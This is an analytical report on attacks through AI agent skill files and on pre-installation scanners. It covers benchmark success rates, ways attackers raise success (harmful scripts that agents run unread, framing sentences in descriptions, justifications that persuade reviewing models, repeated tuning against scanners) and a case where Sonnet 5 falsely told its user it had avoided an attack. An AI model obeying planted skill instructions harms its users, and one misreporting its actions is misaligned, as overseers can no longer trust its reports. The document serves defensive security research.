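Attackers succeed more often when they can add a script to the skill than when they can only add text. In Schmotz and colleagues' comparison, plainly malicious instructions succeeded 62.8% of the time when a script contained the harmful part and 53.7% of the time when SKILL.md spelled it out. In many cases the agent ran the script without opening it. The researchers suggest that training has taught models to recognise harmful code when they read it, which doesn't help when they run a script unread.

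The size of this gap is uncertain. In the paper's text, the average advantage of scripts is more than 30 percentage points, but in its table the advantage is 9 points for plainly malicious instructions and 18 for context-dependent ones. The comparison must also use a different mix of models or instructions from the main results, because the eight models above average 38% in a single run, well below 53.7%.

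An attacker can also raise the success rate by adding one sentence to the skill's description that presents the malicious step as part of what the skill does. When the system prompt contained no extra security rules, this raised the average success rate across GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini from 46.8% to 64.5%. The description appears in the system prompt, so the agent reads the added sentence before it reaches the malicious step in SKILL.md.

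It is less clear that a long skill hides an attack better. Attacks succeeded most often in the skills for Word documents and presentations, at about 45% each, and these skills had roughly 200,000 and 250,000 characters. But no attack succeeded in another long skill, which had 87,000 characters, and attacks in one of the five shortest skills succeeded 19.3% of the time. The skills also contained different attacks, so length may not explain the differences in success rate.

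### What an attacker gains by trying again

An attacker doesn't have to succeed at the first attempt. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For Opus 4.5, $p$ is 0.159. The probability of five failures in a row is $0.841^5$, or about 0.42, so the formula predicts that 58% of the instructions would succeed at least once in five tries. The measured rate for several varied runs was 16.7%, hardly more than the 15.9% for one run.

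One possible reason is that the tries weren't independent. As an invented example, suppose that an agent carries out 16 of 100 malicious instructions every time and refuses the other 84 every time. The attacker succeeds with 16% of the instructions after one run, and with the same 16% after five runs or fifty. If every instruction instead had a 16% chance on every run, five runs would bring the total to 58%. Most cases lie somewhere between. If instruction $i$ succeeds with its own probability $p_i$, and there are $N$ instructions, the expected share that succeed at least once is

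$$\bar{P}_n = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^n$$

This is at most what the simple formula gives for the average $p$, and the gap widens the more the instructions differ. If an agent is very consistent, an attacker gains little by repeating an instruction and much more by finding a different one that works.

The data don't settle whether Opus 4.5 is consistent in this way, because the two columns cover different tests. The single-run rate comes from 82 cases and the repeated runs from 36 instructions. If those 36 were harder for the attacker, with a single-run rate of just 3.6%, five independent tries would also give 16.7%. Haiku 4.5's results show how much the choice of cases can matter. Its rate for five positions is slightly lower than its rate for one run, which would make no sense if both rates covered the same instructions.

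The number of tries is also uncertain. It was five per instruction according to the caption to the results, but it varied according to the text. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 29% with two tries and 41% with three, both well above 16.7%. In the middle column, where the number was definitely five, every model's result is also below the formula's prediction, by 25 to 39 percentage points. Dependence between tries therefore probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can tell how much without the results for each instruction.

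The formula also overstates an attacker's chances with ordinary prompt injection. It is tolerably accurate for a few attempts against a strong model, but the error grows with more attempts. On the older Gray Swan benchmark, where 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 on the newer benchmark as 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% within 15, compared with a prediction of about 7%.

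Once someone publishes a malicious skill, every use of it is another try. The expected number of successes is the number of uses multiplied by the average success rate, even if the tries aren't independent. If 1,000 people each use the skill once and their agents run the attack 1% of the time, about ten people will be harmed. So an attack may be worthwhile for the attacker even if its success rate on a benchmark looks very low.

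### Not running an attack is different from refusing it

Skill-Inject counts how often the attack ran. When it didn't, the agent may have refused, but it may also have overlooked the instruction, skipped the step as unnecessary or given up on the task. GPT-4, a much older model, carried out the fewest attacks of the models tested and also completed the fewest user tasks. Schmotz and colleagues attribute this largely to its short context window, which was too small for many of the skills, so the model missed the malicious instruction along with the legitimate ones.

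Haiku 4.5's low rate may be partly due to a similar cause, since an agent that follows less of a skill will also follow less of the attack in it. In the tests with context-dependent instructions, Haiku 4.5 completed 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5.

Explicit refusals are very rare, at least for ordinary prompt injection. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long tasks, with instructions planted in places such as project files, configuration files and terminal output. The newest models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model labelled each run as compromised, not compromised or a refusal. Without defences, the attack succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models, yet no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. In the great majority of runs, the attack failed without a refusal.

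That fits the training described in the previous section, which mostly rewards a model for ignoring a planted instruction and continuing the task. During a task, this can be a good outcome, since the user gets the finished work and the attacker gets nothing. But the malicious skill stays installed and the user may never learn of it, so the agent has to avoid the same instruction the next time. *SkillHarm* (2026), a benchmark of 879 attacks through skills, therefore reports a separate refusal rate, counting only runs where the agent notices the suspicious content and explicitly refuses to follow it. This rate is more relevant to a check at installation.

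### A newer model can be worse

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes a test with a real malicious skill. The skill offered Claude Code users a place on a leaderboard if they uploaded their usage statistics. Along with the statistics, it collected the user's GitHub access token, which could give the recipient access to the user's private code. The researchers redirected the upload to their own server, left the rest of the skill unchanged, and ran it in Claude Code.

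With Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting, the agent recognised the theft, described it and refused to continue. With Opus 4.7, the next version, the agent consistently ran the skill without noticing anything wrong. Datadog Security Labs doesn't give the number of runs or say whether the reasoning setting was the same, and it warns readers not to treat the result as a guarantee about any model version. The result also covers only one skill, and the attack was fairly subtle because a user would expect a leaderboard skill to upload a report, and only the token was out of place.

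Even so, a user who relied on the model to refuse would have lost protection against this skill by upgrading from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Few people would think of such an upgrade as a security decision. A company that counts on refusals would need to test each new version on a collection of malicious skills before switching, and probably test again whenever it changes the reasoning setting or the agent program.

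There are few comparable results for models from the second half of 2026. *One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in the style of Skill-Inject on Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, with two runs per case. The attack took effect at least once in 44.7% of cases, although the agent voiced suspicion in about half of all runs. The single-run rate is therefore between about 22%, if no attack worked twice, and 44.7%, if every successful attack worked both times. This range isn't directly comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 46.3%, because the harmful actions were different and some were less blatant than ransomware. It does show that a recent model with strong defensive habits still carries out many attacks that arrive through a skill.

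An agent's own account of what it did may also be wrong. In PromptArmor's *Anthropic’s Skill Scanner Defeated by Backdoored Skills*, Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 all ran a harmful skill, while Opus 5 did not. Sonnet 5 then told the user that it had avoided the attack. The harmful part wasn't in the skill's text, so this didn't test whether the models would refuse a written instruction. But Sonnet 5's false report is a good reason to judge refusals from a record of commands, as Skill-Inject does, and not from the agent's final message.

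### When the user is the wrongdoer

Some skills are meant to help their user harm somebody else, for example through fraud, hacking or spying. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *HARMFULSKILLBENCH*, call these harmful skills, to distinguish them from malicious skills, which attack the user. They estimate that 4,858 of 98,440 skills on two marketplaces were harmful in March 2026. That figure includes skills that give medical, legal or financial advice without suitable safeguards, and it isn't comparable with the counts of malicious skills given earlier.

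One study tested six models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on 200 harmful skills. When users made harmful requests with no skill installed, the responses had an average harm score of 0.27 (higher is worse). The same requests scored 0.47 with a matching skill installed. The score rose to 0.76 when the user named no harmful task and only asked the agent to plan what the skill was designed to do. The models were evidently better at refusing a harmful aim when the user stated it than when it appeared only in a skill. Refusal training would be expected to have this effect, because it mostly uses harmful requests from users. An attacker could use the same weakness against the user, but these scores don't measure that.

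### What refusal in use implies for a check at installation

In the tests of malicious skills, the skill was already in place when the agent began its task. The agents had no chance to reject it beforehand, so these figures don't measure the share of malicious skills that an agent would refuse to install, which could be higher or lower.

There are two reasons to expect better results from a check at installation. First, a model that only has to judge a skill isn't also trying to finish a task. Sonnet 4.5 carried out 46.3% of the plainly malicious instructions while using skills, but when Schmotz and colleagues asked it directly whether altered skills were safe, it recommended only about one in ten of them. Second, the lack of a user task at installation should probably matter little for plainly malicious instructions. When the researchers tested the same skill and ransomware instruction with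 four different user requests, they found no significant difference in how often the attack succeeded.

A check at installation has to meet a stricter standard, because the reviewer can't ignore a malicious line the way an agent using the skill can. The reviewer also has to open every script, which agents using skills often failed to do. An attacker can test the skill against the same kind of check before publishing it.

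If the check at installation misses a malicious skill, the agent may still refuse the skill's instructions later. How much this helps depends on whether the check and the agent tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose the check misses 10% of malicious skills and the agent carries out half of all attacks. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 5% of attacks get through. If the agent would carry out every attack that the check misses, 10% get through, and the agent's refusals add no protection. Such overlap seems more likely when the same model does both jobs, which is a reason to have a different model read the skill at installation.

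## How does a model screen a skill before installation, and how accurate is it?

A screening model reads a skill's files and judges whether the skill is safe to install. In published tests, the better screening models caught about 85% to 98% of malicious skills, but they also flagged between 3% and 37% of harmless ones. Malicious skills are rare, so at those rates most flagged skills are harmless. These tests did not use attacks tailored to the scanners. When security researchers tailored some, they got malicious skills past every scanner they tried.

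### Screening in companies and marketplaces

Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes the company's check for Enterprise customers. When someone uploads or edits a third-party skill, Claude reads it in an environment separate from the user's sessions, usually within a minute or two, and returns one of three results. A skill that passes installs with no message. A warning means Claude couldn't fully verify the skill, and the user must acknowledge a caution banner before using it. A fail means Claude found malicious content, and the user can't use the skill. The check also covers plugins, which can bundle several skills with other extensions.

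Scanning is on by default for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. It doesn't cover skills that were in the organisation before scanning began, skills that users create with Claude, or skills that arrive through a connected MCP server (a program that supplies an agent with tools and data). Organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use the set-up for American health-privacy law get no scans, which leaves out some of the companies with the most sensitive data.

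Only an owner of the organisation, or someone whose role lets them manage its skills, can override a block. They can choose "Allow anyway" for one version of the skill, and Claude scans the next version afresh. This also removes the banner for everyone else with access, so a colleague who opens the skill later won't see that the scan blocked it. Anthropic says a pass means only that the scan found no sign of a skill built to misuse its access. It gives no accuracy figures with that description, and the security company PromptArmor has got backdoored skills past the scanner.

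Public marketplaces combine several checks. Trail of Bits describes two on ClawHub. The first is VirusTotal, a Google service that compares files with known malware and has a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, examine them. The second is ClawScan, OpenClaw's own check, which uses a language model (GPT-5.5 by default). *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) describes how ClawScan worked at the end of May 2026. It took in results from VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector, along with information about where the skill came from, and then rated the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Skills.sh, another marketplace, relies on the outside services Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk.

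### Asking a model whether a skill is safe

The simplest way to screen a skill is to show it to a model and ask for its opinion. The Skill-Inject benchmark paper tested seven models from 2025 this way, using both clean skills and skills with a planted malicious instruction. Each model saw the text of SKILL.md and any scripts, and had to say whether it would recommend the skill. It had to answer yes or no, even if unsure, and then give its reasons.

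| Model | Clean skills approved | Altered skills approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 95.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.2% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 97.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.1% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 98.5% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini approved the most clean skills, but it also approved more than a third of the altered ones, so it was mostly just lenient. Opus 4.5 did well on both clean and altered skills.

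These are good results for a one-line question, but the test was small. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 68 skills, in which case Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected two clean skills and wrongly approved three altered ones. Skill-Inject contains only 23 different skills, so many of the 68 clean ones would have been repeats. The real false-alarm rate could easily be several times higher or lower than 2.9%.

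### What a flag means when few skills are malicious

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 1.9% of them are malicious, the share Snyk confirmed in its February 2026 audit. Opus 4.5 screens them all and makes errors at the rates in the table.

- Of the 190 malicious skills, it catches about 182 and misses 8.
- Of the 9,810 harmless skills, it wrongly flags about 284.

It therefore flags about 466 skills, of which 39% are malicious. Someone who sees a flag is more likely to be looking at a harmless skill than a malicious one, even though the model gets at least 95% of both kinds right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of skills is malicious, and the scanner flags a share $r$ of the malicious skills and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

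$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

A pass is much more informative in this example, because only about 8 of the 9,534 skills that pass are malicious. That is one in 1,140, compared with one in 53 before screening.

The share of flagged skills that are malicious depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the catch rate. Catching every malicious skill would raise that share only from 39% to 40%, while halving the number of false alarms would raise it to 56%.

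The calculation assumes that error rates in a real marketplace would match those on Skill-Inject. This is doubtful, because real skills are much more varied than 23 examples and real attackers may write better attacks. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, which a test this small can't rule out, only 16% of flagged skills would be malicious. The result depends just as much on the share of skills in the marketplace that are malicious. The audit by Liu and colleagues found a share of 0.16%, and at that rate only 5% of the skills that Opus 4.5 flagged would be malicious.

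### Where to set the threshold

Many scanners produce a score, and the operator must choose the score at which a skill is blocked. A lower threshold catches more malicious skills but also blocks more harmless ones, so the right choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

Let $p$ be the probability that a skill is malicious, given what the scanner found. Let $C_M$ be the harm from installing a malicious skill, and $C_B$ the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one. Allowing the skill has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_B$. Blocking is cheaper when

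$$p > \frac{C_B}{C_B + C_M}$$

If a malicious skill does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the operator should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being malicious. The flagged skills in the example have a 39% chance, so it makes sense to block them even though most are harmless. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, and the same flag wouldn't justify a block.

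An operator can also send doubtful skills to a human reviewer. Suppose a review costs $C_R$ and the reviewer is always right. Reviewing is then better than allowing if $p$ is above $C_R/C_M$, and better than blocking if $p$ is below $1 - C_R/C_B$. Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs 1 unit, a wrongful block 10 and a malicious installation 1,000. The operator should then allow skills with less than a 0.1% chance of being malicious, block those above 90% and review the rest. With Opus 4.5 as the screening model, approved skills have about a 0.09% chance of being malicious, so they would be installed without review, while flagged skills would go to the reviewer.

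Anthropic's warning result is one such middle option, but it leaves the user to review the skill. The warning helps only if the user reads the skill and can tell what it would do.

All of this requires $p$ to be a realistic probability. Developers often tune scanners on test sets in which half the skills are malicious. A score that means a 90% chance that a skill is malicious on such a set means about a 15% chance in a marketplace where 1.9% of skills are malicious.

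### Accuracy by type of attack

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on a much larger collection of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The researchers used a language model modified to remove its trained tendency to refuse, which wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills by adding attacks to ordinary skills. They collected another 703 from ClawHub and took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. They kept a generated skill only if a trial run in an isolated container confirmed the attack.

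The table gives results for three scanners that use a language model, and for one of them with the model turned off. The last three columns show how many attacks each scanner caught when the attack was in code, in written instructions, or split between the two.

| Scanner | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious skills caught | In code | In instructions | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
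| Sentry, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.4% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco, with GPT-5.4-mini | 36.6% | 92.7% | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, with GPT-5.4-mini | 15.5% | 86.6% | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, without a language model | 9.6% | 35.6% | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

Without a language model, Cisco's scanner relies on program analysis. It searches for known patterns and traces how data and control move through a script, for example from a file of passwords to a network connection. Its best result was catching 77.3% of the split attacks in which the instructions tell the agent to download a file and a script then runs that file. It caught less than a fifth of the attacks in written instructions, because they contain no program to analyse. Adding GPT-5.4-mini raised the share of malicious skills caught from 35.6% to 92.7%, but also nearly quadrupled the false alarms.

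Written instructions were the hardest type for every scanner in the table. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4-mini each caught only about a third of the skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers, probably because harmless skills also contain instructions about the agent's role and what its output should look like. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest scanner collapses on attacks of this type, but the detailed results don't support this. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of them, while the other scanners' detection rates dropped.

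Sentry's flags would be wrong far more often in a marketplace where few skills are malicious than on the benchmark, where about half were. On the benchmark, 80.5% of the skills it flagged were malicious. In the marketplace of 10,000 skills, it would catch 187 of the 190 malicious ones but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones, so only 7.5% of the flagged skills would be malicious.

The benchmark may also be somewhat easy for screening models. Guo and colleagues accepted a written attack if the agent either obeyed it or noticed and refused it, so the benchmark may include attacks that a model had already spotted. On the other hand, a few of the false alarms could be correct, because the researchers didn't individually check the skills they counted as harmless. These were ClawHub's most popular skills, and all had passed the marketplace's own screening.

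The ranking of the scanners changes completely when only the 703 real malicious skills are counted. VirusTotal caught just 21.6% of the full collection but 87.9% of the real skills, ahead of AI-Infra-Guard at 74.0%. This is because 86.6% of the real skills were used to install malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. Two accounts had published 81% of the real skills. VirusTotal caught only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly. It is therefore very useful against the mass campaigns that marketplaces have seen so far, but nearly useless against an attacker who only writes instructions. It also flagged only four harmless skills, though that result is partly circular because VirusTotal is one of the checks that ClawHub uses.

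Detectors made for ordinary prompt injection did badly on skills. Spotting instructions doesn't help identify a malicious skill, because the whole file consists of instructions. One detector, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the collection, including all 4,000 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, rarely flagged a harmless skill but caught only 12.9% of the malicious ones.

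Guo and colleagues also paired these detectors with scanners made for malicious software packages. Some pairs caught nearly all malicious skills when a flag from either tool was enough to block a skill, but they also blocked most harmless ones. When both tools had to flag a skill, some pairs produced no false alarms but caught at most 5% of malicious skills. Whether a step is malicious often depends on whether the skill's purpose justifies it. Tools that examine only the code or only the wording can't determine this, even when their verdicts are compared.

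### Reading only the suspicious passages

A model that reads every skill in full costs more as skills get longer and more numerous. Trail of Bits notes that this pushes operators towards weaker models and shortened inputs. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, propose a cheaper method called Locate-and-Judge:

1. A program splits the skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code.
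2. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reads the skill as if it were about to follow it. The program records how much attention each passage draws, meaning how heavily the model relies on that passage as it processes the text.
3. The five passages that draw the most attention go to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores each one for malice.
4. The program flags the skill if the highest score is above a threshold.

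The idea is that an agent will follow a planted instruction only if the instruction captures its attention. The planted passage only needs to rank among the top five, since ranking first would be unlikely in a file full of instructions.

The researchers considered three thresholds. One gave the best overall balance, one kept false alarms to at most 5%, and one produced no false alarms on the skills used for tuning. They chose the strictest for their marketplace scan because a person would have to review every flag. At that threshold, the method caught 11 of the 21 malicious skills in a test set and raised no false alarms on the 120 harmless ones. DeepSeek caught only 10 when it scored every passage, so the ranking saved money without losing accuracy. The ranking put the planted passage in the top five for 18 of the 21 malicious skills, so most of the misses happened when DeepSeek scored the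 passages.

The scan covered 134,934 skills from Lobehub, ClawHub and Skills.sh and cost about $34, compared with about $76 for having DeepSeek read each skill in full. Two reviewers then examined 359 flagged skills. They agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms. Another 80 were tools for hacking or security testing that didn't attack their own user, and the reviewers couldn't settle the remaining 121.

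From these counts, Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83% (131 of 158), which excludes the 121 disputed cases. Precision would be 47% if all the disputed skills were harmless and 90% if all were malicious. Two security specialists who had the full text couldn't agree on these skills, so a model can hardly be expected to judge every flagged skill correctly.

Locate-and-Judge was better than a full reading at finding disguised attacks. Of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 looked like ordinary tools, such as a credential backup that uploaded the user's private keys. Locate-and-Judge found 68 of these, while DeepSeek found 37 when it read the whole skill. The researchers think pages of harmless documentation make the attack harder to detect. However, full reading did better on some short installation commands, which the program hadn't separated from the surrounding text.

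These catch rates count only malicious skills that at least one of the two methods flagged. The number that both missed is unknown, but the laboratory test, in which the method missed 10 of 21, suggests that it is large. The same problem affects a comparison with two existing scanners, because the 65 malicious skills used were in the reviewed set only because Locate-and-Judge or DeepSeek had flagged them. Locate-and-Judge caught 62 of the 65, SkillSpector 13 and Cisco's scanner 10.

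### When scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues had results from three scanners for nearly all of the 67,453 skills then on ClawHub. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the fixed rules 6.6%. Together the scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but only 468 of these, or 0.69% of the marketplace, were flagged by all three.

Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement between scanners, because SkillSpector flags far more skills than the others and accounts for nine in ten of the single flags. But VirusTotal and the fixed rules flag similar numbers of skills, and they agreed on only 586, compared with about 340 if they had flagged skills at random.

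The scanners disagree mainly because they look for different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware in the bundled files. The fixed rules look for risky code and exposed passwords. SkillSpector looks at how much power a skill requests and whether the skill discloses it. For example, it gave its maximum risk score to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to their computer, because the skill uses the login from the user's desktop app. The skill discloses this, and ClawScan rated it clean. But ClawScan rated a skill for controlling a Roku television suspicious because it had ways of receiving commands that it didn't properly disclose, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it.

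Koc and colleagues also argue that SkillSpector and VirusTotal specialise in different threats. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150. SkillSpector had results for only 14 and flagged all of them, so its lower count is no evidence that it overlooks malware.

The study can't show which scanner is right, because no person checked the ratings it released. GPT-5.5 made 99.6% of them after seeing the scanners' results. The study does show that the number of skills blocked depends heavily on how an operator combines the scanners. Blocking every skill that any of the three flagged would have removed 52.8% of the marketplace, while blocking only those that all three flagged would have removed 0.69%. Operators therefore need some way to judge the skills that only one or two scanners flag, and ClawHub leaves most of that judgement to a language model.

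### How a skill can persuade its reviewer

A screening model has to read text written by the attacker, which can include orders to the model, such as to approve the skill. Training against prompt injection should help with this, since such orders are out of place in a file that the model is only supposed to assess. But the attacker can also explain why a suspicious step is normal. The model should consider such explanations, because honest authors give them too.

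Trail of Bits tested both of ClawHub's checks, Cisco's scanner and the three services on skills.sh, and got malicious skills past all of them. Three of its four test skills took less than an hour in total to write and relied on material that the scanners skipped or couldn't interpret. The fourth, which took a few hours, openly made a harmful change to a developer's settings but described it as standard company configuration.

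Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected the change but gave it a low severity and rated the skill safe. It gave more weight to the risk that the skill, if leaked, could reveal details of the company's internal network. The company did not exist, but the skill gave the model no way to check that, and the model assessed the risks as if the attacker's account were true.

A screening model should not ignore a skill's explanations for suspicious behavior, because some are true. Anthropic's own skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files include a script that loads extra code into another program, LibreOffice, to get around a restriction in some isolated environments. Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine a more suspicious thing for a skill to do. The script explains why it does this, and the explanation is almost certainly true. Cisco's scanner accepted it; the language model rated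 the severity low and a fixed rule rated it medium. A stricter scanner would have blocked this legitimate skill, but Cisco's scanner also accepted the explanation in a malicious skill and let the attack through. The text alone gives the scanner little basis for treating the two skills differently, although knowing who published each one would help.

### Why a fixed scanner favours the attacker

An attacker can keep revising a skill until a fixed scanner passes it. If the scanner misses 4.4% of malicious skills, as Opus 4.5 did in Skill-Inject, an attacker who submits unrelated skills would need about 23 attempts on average to get one through, and would have an 89% chance of success within 50. In practice it should take fewer, because the attacker learns from each result what to change. Trail of Bits found the right wording for its persuasive skill by trial and error, and writes that having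 a fixed scanner to test against made this trivial.

The attempts also take very little effort. Cisco's scanner is open source, so an attacker can run it privately, read its findings and publish only the version that passes. Even a scanner that runs on the operator's own servers can help an attacker if it explains its decisions. When Anthropic's scanner blocks a skill, the banner gives the specific reason. An honest author needs this to fix a false alarm, but an attacker with an Enterprise account could use it to improve an attack.

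Four skills by professional testers can't establish Trail of Bits' conclusion that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills, and they don't show what share of ordinary malicious skills get through. Scanning is still worth doing because most attackers on ClawHub evidently make little effort to avoid detection. VirusTotal alone caught 87.9% of the real malicious skills in MalSkillBench. But a benchmark's catch rate is measured on skills from attackers who never saw the scanner, so it will overstate the protection against anyone who has tested a skill on it first.

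## Why can the same instruction be harmless in one setting and harmful in another?

An instruction's effect can depend on facts that aren't in the skill, so even a screening model that understood every line would misjudge some skills. Unlike an order to encrypt files for ransom, a context-dependent instruction is proper in one setting and harmful in another. A check at installation can judge such an instruction reliably only if it has information about the person or company installing the skill. In the main published test, models from 2025 used that information poorly when they had it.

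### One backup instruction in two companies

In one example from Skill-Inject, Schmotz and colleagues added a line to the design advice in a skill for making presentations. The line told the agent to send a backup to "our central server" after every change to a document.

Suppose an engineering firm runs this server and requires the backups so that it loses at most one edit when a laptop breaks. An employee puts the skill in a public GitHub repository, where someone at a law firm finds and installs it. The law firm's agent now sends draft contracts to an engineering firm that has no right to see them. The skill's text is the same, and its author meant no harm. An attacker who owned the server could have published the same text.

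### Why a fixed verdict fails in one of them

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves a theorem about cases like this. The theorem concerns an agent deciding whether to act, but the reasoning applies equally to a check that decides whether to approve a skill.

Let $w^+$ be the engineering firm, where the backup is proper, and $w^-$ the law firm, where it is a leak. Let $O(w)$ be everything the check can observe in setting $w$, and let $\pi(o)$ be the probability that it approves the skill after observing $o$. If the check reads only the skill's files, it observes the same thing in both firms, so $O(w^+) = O(w^-)$. It must then approve the skill with the same probability, $p$, in both. It makes a mistake at the law firm if it approves and at the engineering firm if it rejects, so the probabilities of the two mistakes add up to 1:

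$$\underbrace{\pi(O(w^-))}_{\text{approves the leak}} + \underbrace{1-\pi(O(w^+))}_{\text{rejects the proper backup}} = p + (1-p) = 1$$

A check that always approves the skill is wrong at the law firm, and one that always rejects it is wrong at the engineering firm. A check that chooses at random with equal odds is wrong half the time at each. A more capable model has the same problem, because the skill's text doesn't show which firm is installing it.

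The theorem is conditional. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that it doesn't show that such a pair of settings exists in every deployment. It also ignores how common each setting is, which matters a lot to whoever runs the check. Suppose that a share $q$ of installations happen in firms that have approved the server. As in the previous section, let $C_B$ be the cost of wrongly blocking a skill and $C_M$ the harm from wrongly allowing one. Always blocking costs $q\,C_B$ per installation on average, and always allowing costs $(1-q)\,C_M$. Knowing the setting would avoid both, so the most that this knowledge is worth is the cost of the cheaper policy:

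$$\min\big(q\,C_B,\ (1-q)\,C_M\big)$$

The earlier example assigned illustrative losses of 10 to a wrongful block and 1,000 to a harmful installation. If only 5% of the people installing the skill from a public marketplace work for firms that approved the server, always blocking it produces an average loss of 0.5 per installation. Asking each person a question, with a loss of 1, would be worse. In a company's own skill collection, where perhaps 99% of installations are proper, the average loss is 9.9 from always blocking and 10 from always allowing, so the question is well worth asking. The two-settings argument therefore matters most for skills with many legitimate users. Always refusing a stranger's skill that uploads files to an unknown server would be wrong in some setting, but very few people would be installing it there.

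### Contextual integrity

The theory of contextual integrity addresses a similar problem in privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes it to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which the prominent theories of privacy handled badly. The theory holds that people should gather and pass on information only in ways that suit the context and follow its norms.

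On this view, privacy means that information flows appropriately, not that it stays secret. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) writes that a friend who tells others the details of your troubled marriage breaks a norm, but a landlord who expects tenants to provide details of their finances does not. To judge whether a flow of information is appropriate, one has to specify the sender, the recipient, whom the information is about, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. That condition could be consent or a legal duty.

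For the backup instruction, the five might be as follows:

| | Engineering firm | Law firm | What the skill's text reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | The firm's agent | The firm's agent | Nothing about who will install it |
| Recipient | The firm's own IT department | An unrelated company | An address, and the claim that it is "our" server |
| Subject | The firm's projects | The firm's clients | Nothing |
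| Type of information | Design documents | Confidential contracts | Only that it is whatever the agent edits |
| Transmission principle | Company policy requires backups | Client confidentiality forbids disclosure | Nothing except the author's instruction |

A skill's text leaves most of contextual integrity's five parameters unspecified, and its author can lie about the rest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from flows of information to an agent's actions in general. They treat the sender as the originator of the request, which could be a skill file from an untrusted source, and the transmission principle as the authority the user has given the agent. They describe many existing attacks as supplying a false value for one parameter, which would make the action appropriate if it were true.

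The theory is useful mainly as a list of what a checker needs to find out. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses parts of the theory in formal logic, with norms that can depend on whom the information is about, how someone transmits it, and past and future actions. But someone still has to supply the facts and decide which norms apply, and reasonable people may disagree about the norms.

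### What else a check can do

Besides approving or rejecting a skill, the check could warn the user, ask a question, look up who owns the server or read the company's policy. Each of these helps only if it brings in a fact that differs between the two firms.

A warning would be the same in both firms, because the check reads the same text, and it leaves the decision to someone who may know more. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a scanner that labels a skill suspicious if its behaviour could be malicious or benign depending on context the scanner doesn't have. JFrog's example is a skill that has the agent install another, unverified skill from GitHub for sensitive blockchain transactions. The customer decides how to respond to the label, and JFrog suggests blocking malicious skills but only alerting the security team to suspicious ones. *SkillScreen* (2026) likewise sends skills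 with a high score to a human reviewer. This could work well at the engineering firm, where the security team would recognise its own server immediately, but it works much less well for someone at home who sees a general caution and has no security team.

Many legitimate skills need to read files, contact servers or use credentials, and scanners that look only at the code or description often treat these operations as harmful. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that existing scanners based on language models or agents wrongly flagged 42.85% to 53.68% of harmless skills on one benchmark. Users who get false warnings this often will soon stop reading warnings.

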